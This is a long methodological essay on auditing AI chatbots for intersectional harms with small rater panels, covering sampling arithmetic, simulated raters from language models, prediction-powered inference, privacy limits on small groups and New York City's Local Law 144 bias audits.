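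*Open-ended interview questions and saturation* (Weller, Vickers and colleagues, 2018) argues that researchers usually want the most important themes, not every theme, and that they can judge a theme's importance by how many people mention it or how early it comes up. This works poorly for small groups. On the panel of twelve, a harm particular to Black disabled women might come up only once, and the auditor would rank it near the bottom.

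### Reports and silence

The arithmetic for including a small group on a random panel also gives the chance that a panel will reveal a harm. If the harm affects a share p of a group, and the panel includes n members of the group chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them has experienced it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula gives these probabilities:

| Share of the group affected | One member | Two members | Twelve members |
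|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.50 | 0.75 | More than 0.99 |
| 30 percent | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| 10 percent | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| 2 percent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The last column applies only if all twelve people belong to the group. The panel of twelve has two Black women, so it has about an even chance of missing a harm that affects 30 percent of Black women.

If two people report no harm, that is weak evidence that the harm is rare. If a panel has two Black women and neither mentions a problem, it could still affect as many as 78 percent of Black women, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If twelve Black women mentioned no problem, that limit would fall to 22 percent. A single report can establish that a harm occurs, provided that the auditor can find it in the chatbot's replies, but it gives almost no information about how common the harm is. If one of the two women reports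 it, the share affected could be anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent.

The probabilities in the table also hold only if everyone who has experienced a harm recognizes it and brings it up. Guest and colleagues caution that a participant who doesn't mention something may still have experienced it or think it important. If only half of the affected people speak up, the chance of learning about a harm that affects 30 percent of the group falls from 0.51 to 0.28 with two members, and from 0.99 to 0.86 with twelve. An auditor can improve this chance by asking directly about a suspected problem, at the risk of suggesting it to people who hadn't thought of it.

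The same calculation can be used to check rules for when to stop interviewing. *Dialoguing with algorithms*, a study of how older adults with several illnesses use generative AI for health decisions, planned to stop after three interviews in a row brought no new core themes or distinct subthemes, and it stopped after 16 participants. A theme that one in five such people would raise has a 51 percent chance of not coming up in any three interviews, so three interviews without a new theme are, on their own, weak evidence that none was missed. Over all 16 interviews, the chance of missing that theme falls to 3 percent, but for a theme that one in twenty would raise, it is still 44 percent.

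### A workshop with sixteen people

*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a small qualitative audit at EurIPS 2025, an AI conference. Sixteen queer attendees formed four groups for a 90-minute workshop. Three groups each examined one type of system: a mental health chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot that sells personalized advertising, or a tool that removes sexually explicit images from social media. The fourth examined the work of people who label hateful content to train such tools. The participants worked in AI, but none had formal training in auditing.

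The groups had 30 minutes to fill in a worksheet. It asked them to look for harms at each stage of a system's life, from the choice of problem to evaluation, and to sort them into four categories that other researchers had devised for risks to children online. These are the categories, with an example of what participants raised under each:

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What a system produces, labels or promotes | A mental health chatbot may learn from therapy records that treat being queer as a disorder |
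| Conduct | Behavior that a system enables or makes normal | Advertisers may exploit what a user tells a chatbot about coming out |
| Contact | Connections that a system makes or breaks | Removing images may break up online spaces where isolated queer people find one another |
| Contract | The terms that users and workers have to accept | Queer data workers in countries that criminalize them can't report some harms without risking prosecution |

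The last example depends on a combination of sexuality, job and country. No panel could have found it by labeling a chatbot's replies, because the harm happens to the workers who build the system. The participants also noted that a chatbot might do more good than harm for a queer person with no safe access to a therapist.

All four groups traced harms to the way developers had defined the problem or collected the data. They also noticed that the people most exposed to harm had the least power to challenge the terms they were under. Pranav and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine these early decisions as well as a system's outputs.

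The agreement between groups is weaker evidence than it appears. The worksheet directed every group to the same stages and categories, and Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that this may have produced similar answers. Some scenarios also described harms in advance. The one about data workers, for example, mentioned psychological harm and low pay. Because Pranav and colleagues support many of the participants' points with published research, it is also hard to tell how much of what they report came from the workshop itself.

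Pranav and colleagues present the workshop only as a proof of concept and acknowledge other limits. All sixteen participants came from one conference and had technical backgrounds, and they discussed types of systems instead of testing actual products. The organizers didn't collect demographic information, so nobody can say which intersections were represented, or whether any participant was a Black disabled woman. They also had no conventional technical audit of the same systems for comparison, so the workshop can't show that community members find harms that other auditors miss.

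### WeAudit

Deng and colleagues tested a more structured approach with actual outputs. Their website, WeAudit, lets people enter two prompts into an image generator and compare the results side by side. Users can also see examples of past audits and which topics others have covered. When they find something harmful, they describe what they saw, why it is harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like.

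Forty-five students at an American university used the site to audit Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator. They had 40 minutes to work individually, then three weeks to discuss one another's findings online. They submitted 164 reports, 74 percent of which compared results from different prompts. One student thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" looked fine until seeing that the pictures of "Indian people" were of much higher quality. The student, who comes from Pakistan, called this unfair. Ten professionals who evaluate generative AI reviewed the results and found the reports useful, partly because they explained why someone objected.

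The students focused on race and gender, which accounted for 37 and 32 percent of the 205 tags they used to name affected groups. No report combined education with disability, or sexual orientation with age. Students who viewed more of the worked examples submitted more reports for each prompt they tried, but these reports were often close variations on the examples. A panel that needs examples to get started may therefore find mainly the problems the auditor already had in mind.

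Deng and colleagues then asked 84 online workers to check the reports. On average, about 80 percent of the checkers could understand why the student considered an output harmful. In a few cases, every member of the research team understood the harm but most of the checkers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that those reports came from students whose groups were underrepresented among the checkers. If so, a majority vote would discard the reports an intersectional audit most needs, such as a report of a harm that only the Black disabled woman on the panel of twelve recognized.

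The study doesn't show how well WeAudit would work for the groups most at risk. Deng and colleagues chose students partly to avoid burdening marginalized communities at an early stage. They also had no comparison group that audited the same model without the website, so it is unclear how many of the harms the students would have found anyway.

### From a small panel to a large test

Wylie points out that a single investigation can't have every scientific virtue. Researchers often have to give up detailed evidence about one setting to reach conclusions that apply more widely. An auditor can use the panel to find a problem, then use a large test to measure how often the system produces it.

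To test the Black disabled woman's objection about carers, the auditor first writes a definition that other people can apply, such as "the reply tells the user to let someone else make a decision that the user can make." The woman checks it against replies she did and didn't find objectionable, and they revise it together. The auditor then writes several hundred requests for advice about health, money and housing, each in several versions that differ only in how the user describes themselves. The chatbot answers them all, and coders mark the replies that fit the definition without knowing which version each reply answers.

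Suppose the chatbot defers to someone else in 5 percent of its replies to non-disabled users and 10 percent of its replies to disabled users. If the replies are independent, the auditor needs about 430 per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference. Replies to the same request tend to be alike, so the design effect applies here too. With 20 replies per request and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number rises to about 1,250 per group, which a chatbot can produce in an afternoon.

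The test can also examine interactions in a way the panel can't, because an auditor can choose the race and disability of the user described in a prompt but not those of a rater. Varying gender, race and disability gives eight versions of each request, and the auditor can collect as many replies to each version as they want. That includes the version describing a Black disabled man, a group with no member on the panel. Because the replies are new, the auditor can also test the idea on data other than the data that suggested it.

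Deng and colleagues' students made a rough start on this by comparing pairs of prompts. A developer could follow up the report about Pakistani people by generating a few thousand pictures for each nationality and asking people who can't see the prompts to score the quality of the pictures.

A large test also has limits. Real users seldom start by listing their identities, and a prompt that imitates how a group speaks can easily become a caricature. The test covers only harms that somebody has already named. The auditor can check whether the chatbot defers to carers when the user is a Black disabled man, but nobody on the panel could say what else such a man might object to. The test also doesn't measure how many disabled people mind being told to let a carer decide. The woman who raised the problem can't speak for all of them, and estimating how many agree with her would still require the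 numbers of raters calculated earlier.

The results may also change what the developer needs to fix. If the chatbot deferred to someone else equally often whatever the user's identity, the replies she flagged would still be condescending, but the problem would be in how the chatbot gives advice to everyone.

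## Language models as stand-ins for missing raters

The panel of twelve has no Black disabled men, but a language model can produce ratings in their place within minutes. The auditor tells a second model to rate each of the chatbot's replies as a Black disabled man would. This varies the identity of the judge, whereas a large test of the chatbot varies the identity of the user in the prompt. The same method could add simulated raters to the four cells that have only one rater. The auditor could also ask the twelve raters to predict what Black disabled men would say.

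### Two kinds of prompt

One kind of prompt tells the model to answer as a member of the group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, began each prompt with a short profile, such as being White and 35 to 39 years old. The prompt then showed a Reddit comment, asked how offensive it was and listed five options, from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive." The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each option and compared these probabilities with the shares of real raters from that group who chose each one. Their score is

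score = 1 − distance / 4

where the distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two sets match, multiplied by the number of steps it would move along the scale. A perfect match scores 1.

For one comment about laws on women's bodies, two of four men chose the second-mildest option and two chose the middle one. Llama 70B, an open-weight model, scored 0.91 when it answered as a man. Two of four women chose the mildest option, one the middle and one the harshest. When the model answered as a woman, it put 84 percent of its probability on the mildest option and scored 0.67. Without a profile, it would have scored about 0.76 for the men and 0.64 for the women, so the profile helped much more with the men.

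The other kind of prompt asks for a percentage. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave models an online comment and definitions of toxic language, then asked what percentage of a group, such as women, would rate the comment toxic or very toxic. The model answered with a single number, such as 75%. The researchers squared the difference between this number and the real percentage, then averaged the squares over all comments.

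### The case for asking a model

Amin and colleagues used 120 comments. On average, about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people gave their own ratings of each comment, and the real percentages came from these ratings. Other people and the models predicted the percentages without seeing the ratings.

For all three groups, a single prediction from each of three GPT models had a lower error than a single person's prediction. People tended to underestimate how many members of a group would object. They were also less accurate when predicting the ratings of a group they didn't belong to, especially when women predicted men's ratings.

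Amin and colleagues explain the models' advantage with a formula for the error of an average of k predictions:

mean squared error = bias² + variance × (correlation + (1 − correlation) / k)

Bias is a consistent error in one direction, variance is how much individual predictions scatter, and correlation is how much predictors make the same mistakes. A model gives nearly the same answer every time, so its variance is small and its error is mostly bias. One person's prediction has a large variance, so averaging several people's predictions reduces the error until only their bias and shared mistakes remain.

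The same argument applies to group members who rate for themselves. If they are a random sample of their group, their labels are unbiased, but a single yes or no is a poor estimate of a percentage. For women's ratings, one model prediction was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels, but that average is imprecise. If 30 percent of women object to a comment, the average of four women's labels will typically miss that figure by 23 percentage points.

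An auditor usually wants a group's average over many replies. Under the earlier assumptions, one woman's average over 100 replies typically differs from her group's average by 15.6 points. Two of the smaller models that Amin and colleagues tested had a bias of 9 to 10 points for women. If a model's bias were no larger for Black disabled women, it would probably estimate their average better than the panel's one Black disabled woman could.

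The bias may well be larger when a language model stands in for missing raters. Amin and colleagues expect models to do best for broad groups, when few human ratings are available or the only available raters are outsiders. They expect humans to keep the advantage for specific, cohesive groups and for groups that appear rarely in the training data. Many of the subgroups that concern intersectional auditors fall into these last two categories.

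They tested this on the DICES conversations, using only models because the dataset has no human predictions. All 16 models did worse as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black and Latina women. But several models did better when the target narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men with at most a high-school education. Some of the extra error in the first case may come from the human ratings. If a narrow group has five raters and its true rate is 30 percent, the percentage among those five will typically be off by about 20 points, so even a perfect prediction would appear wrong.

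A model can also estimate each group's ratings fairly well without capturing how the groups differ. To check for this, Amin and colleagues compared predicted differences between two groups with the real differences, comment by comment. For men and women, the best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with the real differences, similar to the correlation for people's predictions. For men and non-binary people, predictions by members of the groups had a correlation of 0.31, while those by three large models had correlations of only 0.05 to 0.08. GPT-5.1 did about as well as people, but only at low or moderate reasoning effort.

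Extra reasoning sometimes made predictions worse because the model began to judge the comment itself. For example, Qwen3 32B reasoned that a comment that included "MEN ARE TRASH" did not target non-binary people. It predicted that 42 percent of them would find the comment toxic, but 89 percent did.

### Profiles that made agreement worse

Occhipinti and colleagues tested whether a profile moves a model's ratings towards those of the group named in the profile. They used 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, trained only to continue text, and the other twelve had been trained further to follow instructions, like the models most people use. They also used 43,402 ratings by 971 people, who had judged how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite emails were and how intimate tweets were.

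Without a profile, the models agreed best with white and college-educated raters. Adding one improved the average score of 10 of the 11 base models but made almost no difference on average to the instruction-tuned ones. That average concealed gains for white raters and men and losses for women, Asian raters and Black raters. The losses were largest for offensiveness, as these results for the instruction-tuned models show. The first two columns are in points on a scale from 0 to 100:

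| Group | Real difference from the average rater | Shift after adding the profile | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.3 | +3.9 | −0.035 |
| Asian raters | −0.3 | +1.0 | −0.035 |
| Black raters | +5.2 | +8.0 | −0.074 |
| Black women | +6.1 | +10.4 | −0.087 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as the average rater did, but the models rated them as more offensive when answering as women. Black women found the comments more offensive than the average rater did, and the models exaggerated this difference by about 70 percent. The loss of 0.087, the largest in the study, is equivalent to moving about a third of the probability one step further from real Black women's ratings.

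The more a profile raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the more agreement the model lost, with a correlation of −0.93. The models' politeness ratings had been too low, and a similar increase in them improved agreement, even though it often went in the opposite direction from the group's real difference. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profiles activate stereotyped expectations of a group. A second prompt, in which the model stated the identity in the first person, produced larger losses.

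These findings are compatible with those of Amin and colleagues, because a model can predict a group's ratings better than most people can and still do worse with a profile than without one. The studies also used different prompts, and Amin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models describe a group's opinions more accurately than they reproduce them in role-play. An auditor who uses a model should therefore ask it to estimate a percentage for the group rather than to answer as a member.

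None of the 23 models is close to the strongest available in late 2026, so newer ones may do better. But although larger models agreed more closely with human raters overall, they gained no more from a profile than smaller ones did.

### Outsiders' views and missing variety

The same problem appears when models write full answers. For *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) recruited 3,200 people to study 16 identities, including Black women and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers collected 100 answers per identity and question from each of four models and measured whether these were more like the answers people gave as themselves or the imagined ones.

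When asked what life is like for a person with impaired vision, the models gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers on 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true on 16 of 24 comparisons for non-binary people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 wrote that it could not fully see the crowds at the border, which implies that blindness would shape a person's opinion of immigration law. Wang and colleagues suggest that outsiders often write the text that names an identity, while members of the group rarely label their own writing. Using names associated with Black Americans usually produced answers closer to those of real Black participants than using the label "Black" did, but no name can indicate a disability.

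They found no such effect when participants judged whether a message was toxic or rewrote it more positively, because identity made little difference to the answers. The evidence therefore counts more against simulated interviews than against simulated labels. For example, a model simulating a Black disabled woman would be a poor source on why the chatbot's deference to carers is a problem.

On nearly every measure, 100 answers from a model also varied less than 100 answers from real members of the group. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five possible positions. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, turned GPT-4's answers into nonsense before they became as varied as people's.

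Simulated raters vary too little, so an auditor who used them to plan a panel would recruit too few people. If real raters in a group have a standard deviation of 15 points but simulated ones have only 5, the auditor would calculate that 8 raters per group are enough to detect a 10-point gap, when 39 are needed.

Wang and colleagues ran the models in 2023, so their results may not describe current models. They expect the two problems to persist in any model trained mainly to predict likely online text, but make no claim about models trained in other ways.

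### Checking a simulated rater

An auditor can't know whether a simulated group is accurate without comparing it with real members of the group. Suppose a model predicts that Black disabled women will call 40 percent of the replies unsafe, and the only one on the panel calls 60 percent unsafe. The earlier interval around her average, 29 to 91 percent, is compatible with that prediction, but also with a prediction of 85 percent. To check the model to within 5 points, the auditor would need about 38 Black disabled women, and an auditor who had that many would have little reason to simulate them. The panel can't be used to check predictions about Black disabled men.

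Large datasets have the same gaps. Occhipinti and colleagues had to leave out non-binary and Hispanic raters because there were too few for comparison. They tested no profile with more than two attributes, and many of the texts had only one Black or Asian rater. Their data did not cover disability.

Testing the model on larger groups, such as Black women or disabled women, is a partial substitute for testing it on Black disabled women. But the DICES results show that a model's error can rise or fall as a group becomes narrower, so good predictions for both larger groups would not guarantee good ones for the smaller group.

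Running more simulated raters makes the model's error harder to see. If the true rate is 40 percent and the model's answers average 60 percent, a thousand simulated raters will give an interval of about 57 to 63 percent, which is narrow but excludes the true rate. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to limit the number. The researcher takes similar questions that real people have already answered, simulates answers to them, and finds how many simulated answers can be used before the resulting intervals miss the human averages too often. If the model matches people poorly, the limit is low and the interval is wide. This is a sensible safeguard for ordinary surveys, but in the paper's tests each question had at least 100 human answers. An auditor would need comparable data from the missing group.

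### Correcting many predictions with a few ratings

Prediction-powered inference is a more general way to combine a few human ratings with many model ratings. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the human ratings to measure the model's average error, then subtract that error:

estimate = average prediction for all N items − average of (prediction − human rating) for the n rated items

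Suppose the auditor wants to know what percentage of 10,000 chatbot replies Black women would call unsafe. The panel's two Black women have both rated the same 100 replies, drawn at random. One called 50 unsafe and the other 20, for an average of 35 percent. A model predicts 30 percent for all 10,000 replies and 28 percent for those 100. Its prediction for the 100 was 7 points too low, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 30 + 7, or 37 percent.

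If a Black disabled woman who called only 15 replies unsafe had been on the panel instead, the women's average would have been 17.5 percent and the corrected estimate 19.5 percent. Replacing one person changes both figures by 17.5 points. The correction fits the model to these two women, who may be more or less strict than Black women in general.

The standard error of the corrected estimate is

√(variance of predictions / N + variance of (prediction − human rating) / n)

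The first term almost vanishes when N is 10,000. The second depends on n, which is 2 rather than 100 when the conclusion is about Black women. Under the earlier assumptions, the standard error of the two women's average is about 11 points. Variation between raters alone would make it 10.6, so predictions that removed every other source of error would lower it by less than a point. To lower it further, the model would have to predict which individual Black women are stricter than others.

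Giving the model less weight doesn't help either. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every prediction by a number λ. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased. But the human ratings keep their full weight, so all the variation between the two women remains.

Researchers often choose λ from the human ratings themselves, on the theory that the result can then never be worse than using those ratings alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only in large samples. If the data follow a bell curve and predictions are unlimited, the standard method improves on the human ratings only when the correlation between predictions and ratings exceeds

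1 / √(n − 2)

For predictions to help with three raters, their correlation with how strict each rater is would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. With two raters, the formula gives no answer. With all twelve, the correlation would have to exceed 0.32, which is probably too much to expect from demographic profiles. If demographics account for about 5 percent of the variance between raters, as Saakyan and colleagues estimated, the correlation would be only about 0.22. The auditor would then need at least 23 raters for the predictions to help at all, and the gain would be tiny.

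The intervals can also be too narrow. Mani and colleagues tested the standard method on protein data, where predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values. With 20 labels, the method's intervals contained the right answer only 87 percent of the time, less often than ordinary intervals did.

Prediction-powered inference is still useful for questions about items. If the same twelve people read 100 of the 10,000 replies, an auditor could use it to estimate how they would have judged all 10,000, which might save the raters weeks of work.

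### Choosing replies for a scarce panel

Simulated ratings are safer to use where a mistake wastes only some of the raters' time. They are probably most useful for choosing which replies a small panel reads. If 2 percent of the 10,000 replies contain a stereotype about disabled women, a random set of 100 will include two of them on average and has a 13 percent chance of including none.

The auditor could instead have a model predict how several groups would rate each of the 10,000 replies, and pick the 60 replies with the largest predicted differences between groups. If one in five of these contained the stereotype, the panel would see about twelve examples. The women on the panel would still decide whether the replies were harmful, so an exaggerated prediction would do little damage.

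The other 40 replies should be a random sample so that the auditor can estimate how often the panel objects to the chatbot's replies in general, which the 60 chosen for likely disagreement can't show. A random sample also gives the panel a chance to find problems the model would miss. Even if the model picked none of the replies with the stereotype, the random 40 would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one. The chance to find missed problems matters most for rare groups, because the weak results for non-binary people suggest that models may be poor at finding the replies on which such groups differ.

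Wang and colleagues also accept simulated participants in pilot studies. An auditor could use them to find confusing instructions or a broken form before recruiting raters. Auditors can also use models to generate a wider range of requests for testing the chatbot, without assigning the models demographic identities. In Wang and colleagues' tests, random personas with details such as pets and favorite meals usually produced more varied answers than identities based on race, gender or disability.

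## What may fairly be said about a group

An auditor who has a result for a very small group can do harm by publishing it or by leaving it out. Publishing it may expose the people in the group, or present one person's opinions as those of a whole population. If the auditor leaves it out, readers see Black disabled women, for example, only as part of the averages for women, Black people and disabled people. Crenshaw criticized the courts for obscuring Black women in this way.

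### When a group's average is one person's answers

Four of the twelve raters on the panel share their combination of gender, race and disability with no other rater, so a table of results broken down by all three would publish their individual totals. Anyone who knew that a particular Black disabled woman had taken part, such as a colleague or the organization that recruited her, could look up how many replies she called unsafe. If the auditor also released the label for each reply, that person could see what she thought of the chatbot's advice on abortion or religion. A rater who expects this may soften her answers, which can bias the results.

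Statistical agencies often set a minimum cell size and publish nothing about smaller groups. The U.S. agency that runs Medicare, for example, doesn't let researchers publish counts of 1 to 10 patients. That rule would leave only the overall average for the panel of twelve. A minimum of five would leave six groups, none of them defined by being Black or disabled: men, women, white raters, non-disabled raters, white non-disabled raters and non-disabled men.

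Readers can sometimes work out a missing number from the published ones. Suppose again that the Black disabled woman called 50 of the 100 replies unsafe and everyone else called 20 unsafe. The auditor withholds her result but reports an average of 30 percent for the three disabled raters and 20 percent for the two white disabled raters. The three raters must have given 90 "unsafe" labels in total and the two white raters 40, which leaves 50 for her. To prevent this, the auditor would have to withhold one of the other two averages as well. In a group of two, each member can also work out the other's result from the group's average. If the auditor reports an average of 35 percent for the two Black women, the one who called 20 replies unsafe can calculate that the other called 50 unsafe.

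Removing names from the ratings isn't enough either. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the hospital records of the governor of Massachusetts in a file without names, by matching his date of birth, sex and postal code to a list of voters. She and Pierangela Samarati then proposed a standard called k-anonymity. A file is k-anonymous if every person in it shares their combination of identifying details with at least k − 1 others. The auditor can raise k by merging categories or dropping axes:

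| Axes in the published file | Size of the smallest group (k) |
|---|---|
| Gender, race and disability | 1 |
| Gender and disability | 1 |
| Race and disability | 1 |
| Gender and race | 2 |
| Disability | 3 |
| Race | 4 |
| Gender | 6 |

No file with two or more axes has a k-anonymity above 2. Releasing a separate file for each axis would not help if each file contained the raters' labels. Two people seldom give the same 100 answers, so anyone could match rows across the files and recover each rater's combination of identities. k-anonymity also fails to protect raters' answers when everyone in a group agrees. If both Black women called a reply unsafe, a reader learns what each of them answered without knowing which row belongs to whom.

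Another option is to add random noise to the results. Differential privacy, which the U.S. Census Bureau adopted for the 2020 census, requires enough noise to mask the effect any one person could have on a published number. In a group of a thousand, one rater can move the average by at most 0.1 points, so at a common setting the noise would typically be about 0.14 points. In a group of two, one rater can move the average by 50 points, and the noise would typically be about 70 points, which would make the result useless.

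Agencies need general rules partly because they can't consult millions of people about each table. An auditor with twelve raters can show each of them the exact wording before publication and ask for permission. Asking only at recruitment is weaker, because nobody knows yet what the results will reveal. Permission also means little if a rater fears losing future work by refusing. One person's consent can also expose someone else. If two of the raters are Black women and one lets the auditor publish her total, publishing their average as well would reveal the other's total.

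Permission solves only the privacy problem, since an average from two raters is just as imprecise after they agree to publish it. A minimum cell size can also mislead, because enough raters to hide individuals may be far too few to describe a group. Ten raters would satisfy many privacy rules, but detecting a 10-point gap took about 39 per group under the earlier assumptions.

### Local Law 144

New York City has had to decide how to report small intersectional groups in law. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of compliance with the law, the city was the first place in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), employers may use certain automated tools to screen applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year and a summary of the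 results is public. The city's rules require separate results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the combination of the two. For each category, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = category's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected category

For tools that give scores, the share of a category scoring above the median takes the place of the selection rate.

After employers, law firms and advocacy groups had commented on earlier drafts, the city added an exception. An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. One of the rules' own examples shows what this can mean. It has 2,571 applicants in 14 combinations of sex and race, three of which fall below 2 percent. These are the results for those three and for the most selected category:

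| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2 percent | 1.00 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 32 | 15 | 46.9 percent | 0.90 |
| Native American or Alaska Native men | 24 | 11 | 45.8 percent | 0.88 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2 percent | 0.79 |

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 indicates a possible problem, and only the last of the 14 ratios is that low. The auditor could leave it out on the grounds that selecting one more of the 17 women would have raised it to 0.90, but the audit would then omit its worst result.

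As a compromise, the city still requires the auditor to publish the excluded category's number of applicants and selection rate, and to justify the exclusion. A reader can then calculate the ratio by dividing 41.2 by 52.2. This seems a reasonable way to handle a small group, because readers see the count and the raw result without an official-looking ratio that one decision could overturn.

The exception is weak because its 2 percent threshold is a share of the data rather than a number of people. With a million applicants, an auditor could leave out a category of 19,000. In the rules' second example, which has 168 applicants, the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women make up more than 2 percent and have to be included. Two of them scored above the median, for an impact ratio of 0.67. If one more had, the ratio would have been 1.00. On a panel of twelve, a single rater is 8 percent,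 so the exception would never apply.

The exception does not protect privacy either. If only one Native American woman applied, the summary would give a selection rate of 0 or 100 percent for her category, and anyone who knew she had applied would learn whether the tool had selected her.

Audits under the law count applicants, not raters, so the 17 women in the example are 17 separate people. The law doesn't require auditors to examine disability, so Black disabled women aren't a category. *Null Compliance* points out that the audits measure only one kind of bias, and only for race and gender.

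In *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, prohibits auditors from guessing applicants' demographics. This avoids false labels but leaves gaps in the data. The guidance's first example excludes 250 people of unknown sex or race, more than all its Native American, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander applicants combined. If an employer has too little data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data or other employers' data, but the department has set no standard for significance or for test data. The law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, although discrimination law still applies.

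In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective," according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

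The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and may now enforce the rules more strictly. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from another law firm, reports that a new commissioner has more money and staff, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The penalties are small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but each day of use counts as a separate violation. The 2 percent exception will probably stay for now, since DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists no change to the hiring-tool rules before July 2027.

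### Merged categories

An auditor can merge small groups instead of leaving them out. In their study of 252 chatbot raters, Homan and colleagues merged seven raters into a single category called "Other" to protect anonymity. Four of the seven were Middle Eastern or North African, one had chosen "Other," and two had preferred not to give their race. Homan and colleagues estimated that this group was 2.6 times as likely as white raters to give an answer other than "safe," and called the difference robust.

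The number is an odds ratio, with a 95 percent interval from 0.89 to 8.28, and has the same conversion problem as the figure for Indigenous raters. Its coefficient implies that college-educated white men of average age in the first phase would withhold a "safe" rating from a typical conversation about 14 percent of the time. For men in the merged category, the figure is 44 percent, but it could be anywhere from 11 to 85 percent. The odds ratio falls from 2.6 to 1.67 in the model without interactions.

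Even a precise estimate would have been hard to interpret, because the four Middle Eastern or North African raters might have been lenient and the other three very strict, or the reverse. Two of the seven had declined to be placed in any racial group. The category does not correspond to any community, so nobody could recruit more of its members to check the result, and developers could not ask them what was wrong with the replies.

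Homan and colleagues also merged several peoples into their Indigenous category. They acknowledge that this hides differences in language, culture and experience, but they did it to protect privacy while still including Indigenous perspectives. This merger is easier to defend than the "Other" category, which exists only because its members fit none of the researchers' other categories. Many Indigenous people call themselves Indigenous and share a history of colonization, so a result for the category could at least lead to a sensible next question.

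It would have been better to include the seven raters' ratings in the overall results but publish no estimate for them as a group. A note could have listed who they were, as far as privacy allowed.

On the panel of twelve, the auditor could merge the Black disabled woman with the other Black woman or with the other disabled woman. Both pairs average 35 percent, so the auditor could publish either "Black women object more" or "disabled women object more." If an auditor has to merge cells, it is therefore better to choose which ones before seeing the ratings, based on the harm under investigation.

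### Speaking for others

An auditor who reports what Black women think is speaking for them, even if the category is sensible and the raters have agreed to publication. In her 1991 essay *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Linda Alcoff argued that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and how others receive them. She warned that when privileged people speak for less privileged ones, they often strengthen the hierarchy between them. One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian novelist who wrote first-person accounts of Native women's lives. Native writers asked Cameron to "move over" because her books were making it harder for their own to find an audience.

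Alcoff thought that speaking only for oneself could be a way of avoiding responsibility, and that nobody can speak in a way that affects only themselves. She recommended that people examine why they want to speak, how their position shapes what they say, whom they answer to and what their words are likely to do. These questions are useful for an auditor. For example, if two Black women on a panel raise few objections to a chatbot, the company might want to announce that Black women consider it safe. The announcement would help the company, but it could make people less likely to believe the next Black woman who complains.

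Letting the Black disabled woman among the raters decide the audit's findings about Black disabled women is a kind of deference that the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò criticized in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020). He accepts that marginalized people often know things that others miss, as standpoint theory holds. But he objects that giving authority to whichever member of a group is present ignores how that person came to be there. The people who reach a seminar or a meeting are often among the more advantaged members of their group.

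Members of a rating panel need spare time, a computer and some contact with whoever is recruiting. The Black disabled women who depend most on a chatbot's medical advice may be those who can't get a doctor's appointment, and they may also be the least likely to hear about the panel. If the one Black disabled woman on the panel sees nothing wrong with the advice, deferring to her could hide the problems these women have with it.

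Táíwò also argued that deference lets the people who defer avoid responsibility. He preferred to judge efforts by what they achieve, and pointed to Flint, Michigan, where residents worked with scientists to prove that their water contained lead. An auditor could follow that example by testing the woman's objection about carers on several hundred requests, instead of accepting it as the view of her group or setting it aside as one person's opinion.

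### Tokens and stereotypes

Organizations sometimes recruit one or two people from a group to look inclusive, without giving them any influence. In the 1970s, the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied the few women in the sales force of a large American company. She used "tokens" for members of a minority that makes up about 15 percent of a group or less. Colleagues noticed these women more than they noticed the men, exaggerated the differences between the sexes, and treated each woman as a representative of all women. The Black disabled woman makes up 8 percent of the panel, which is below Kanter's threshold. Raters who label replies alone at home may avoid most of these pressures, but the pressures could easily return in a group discussion.

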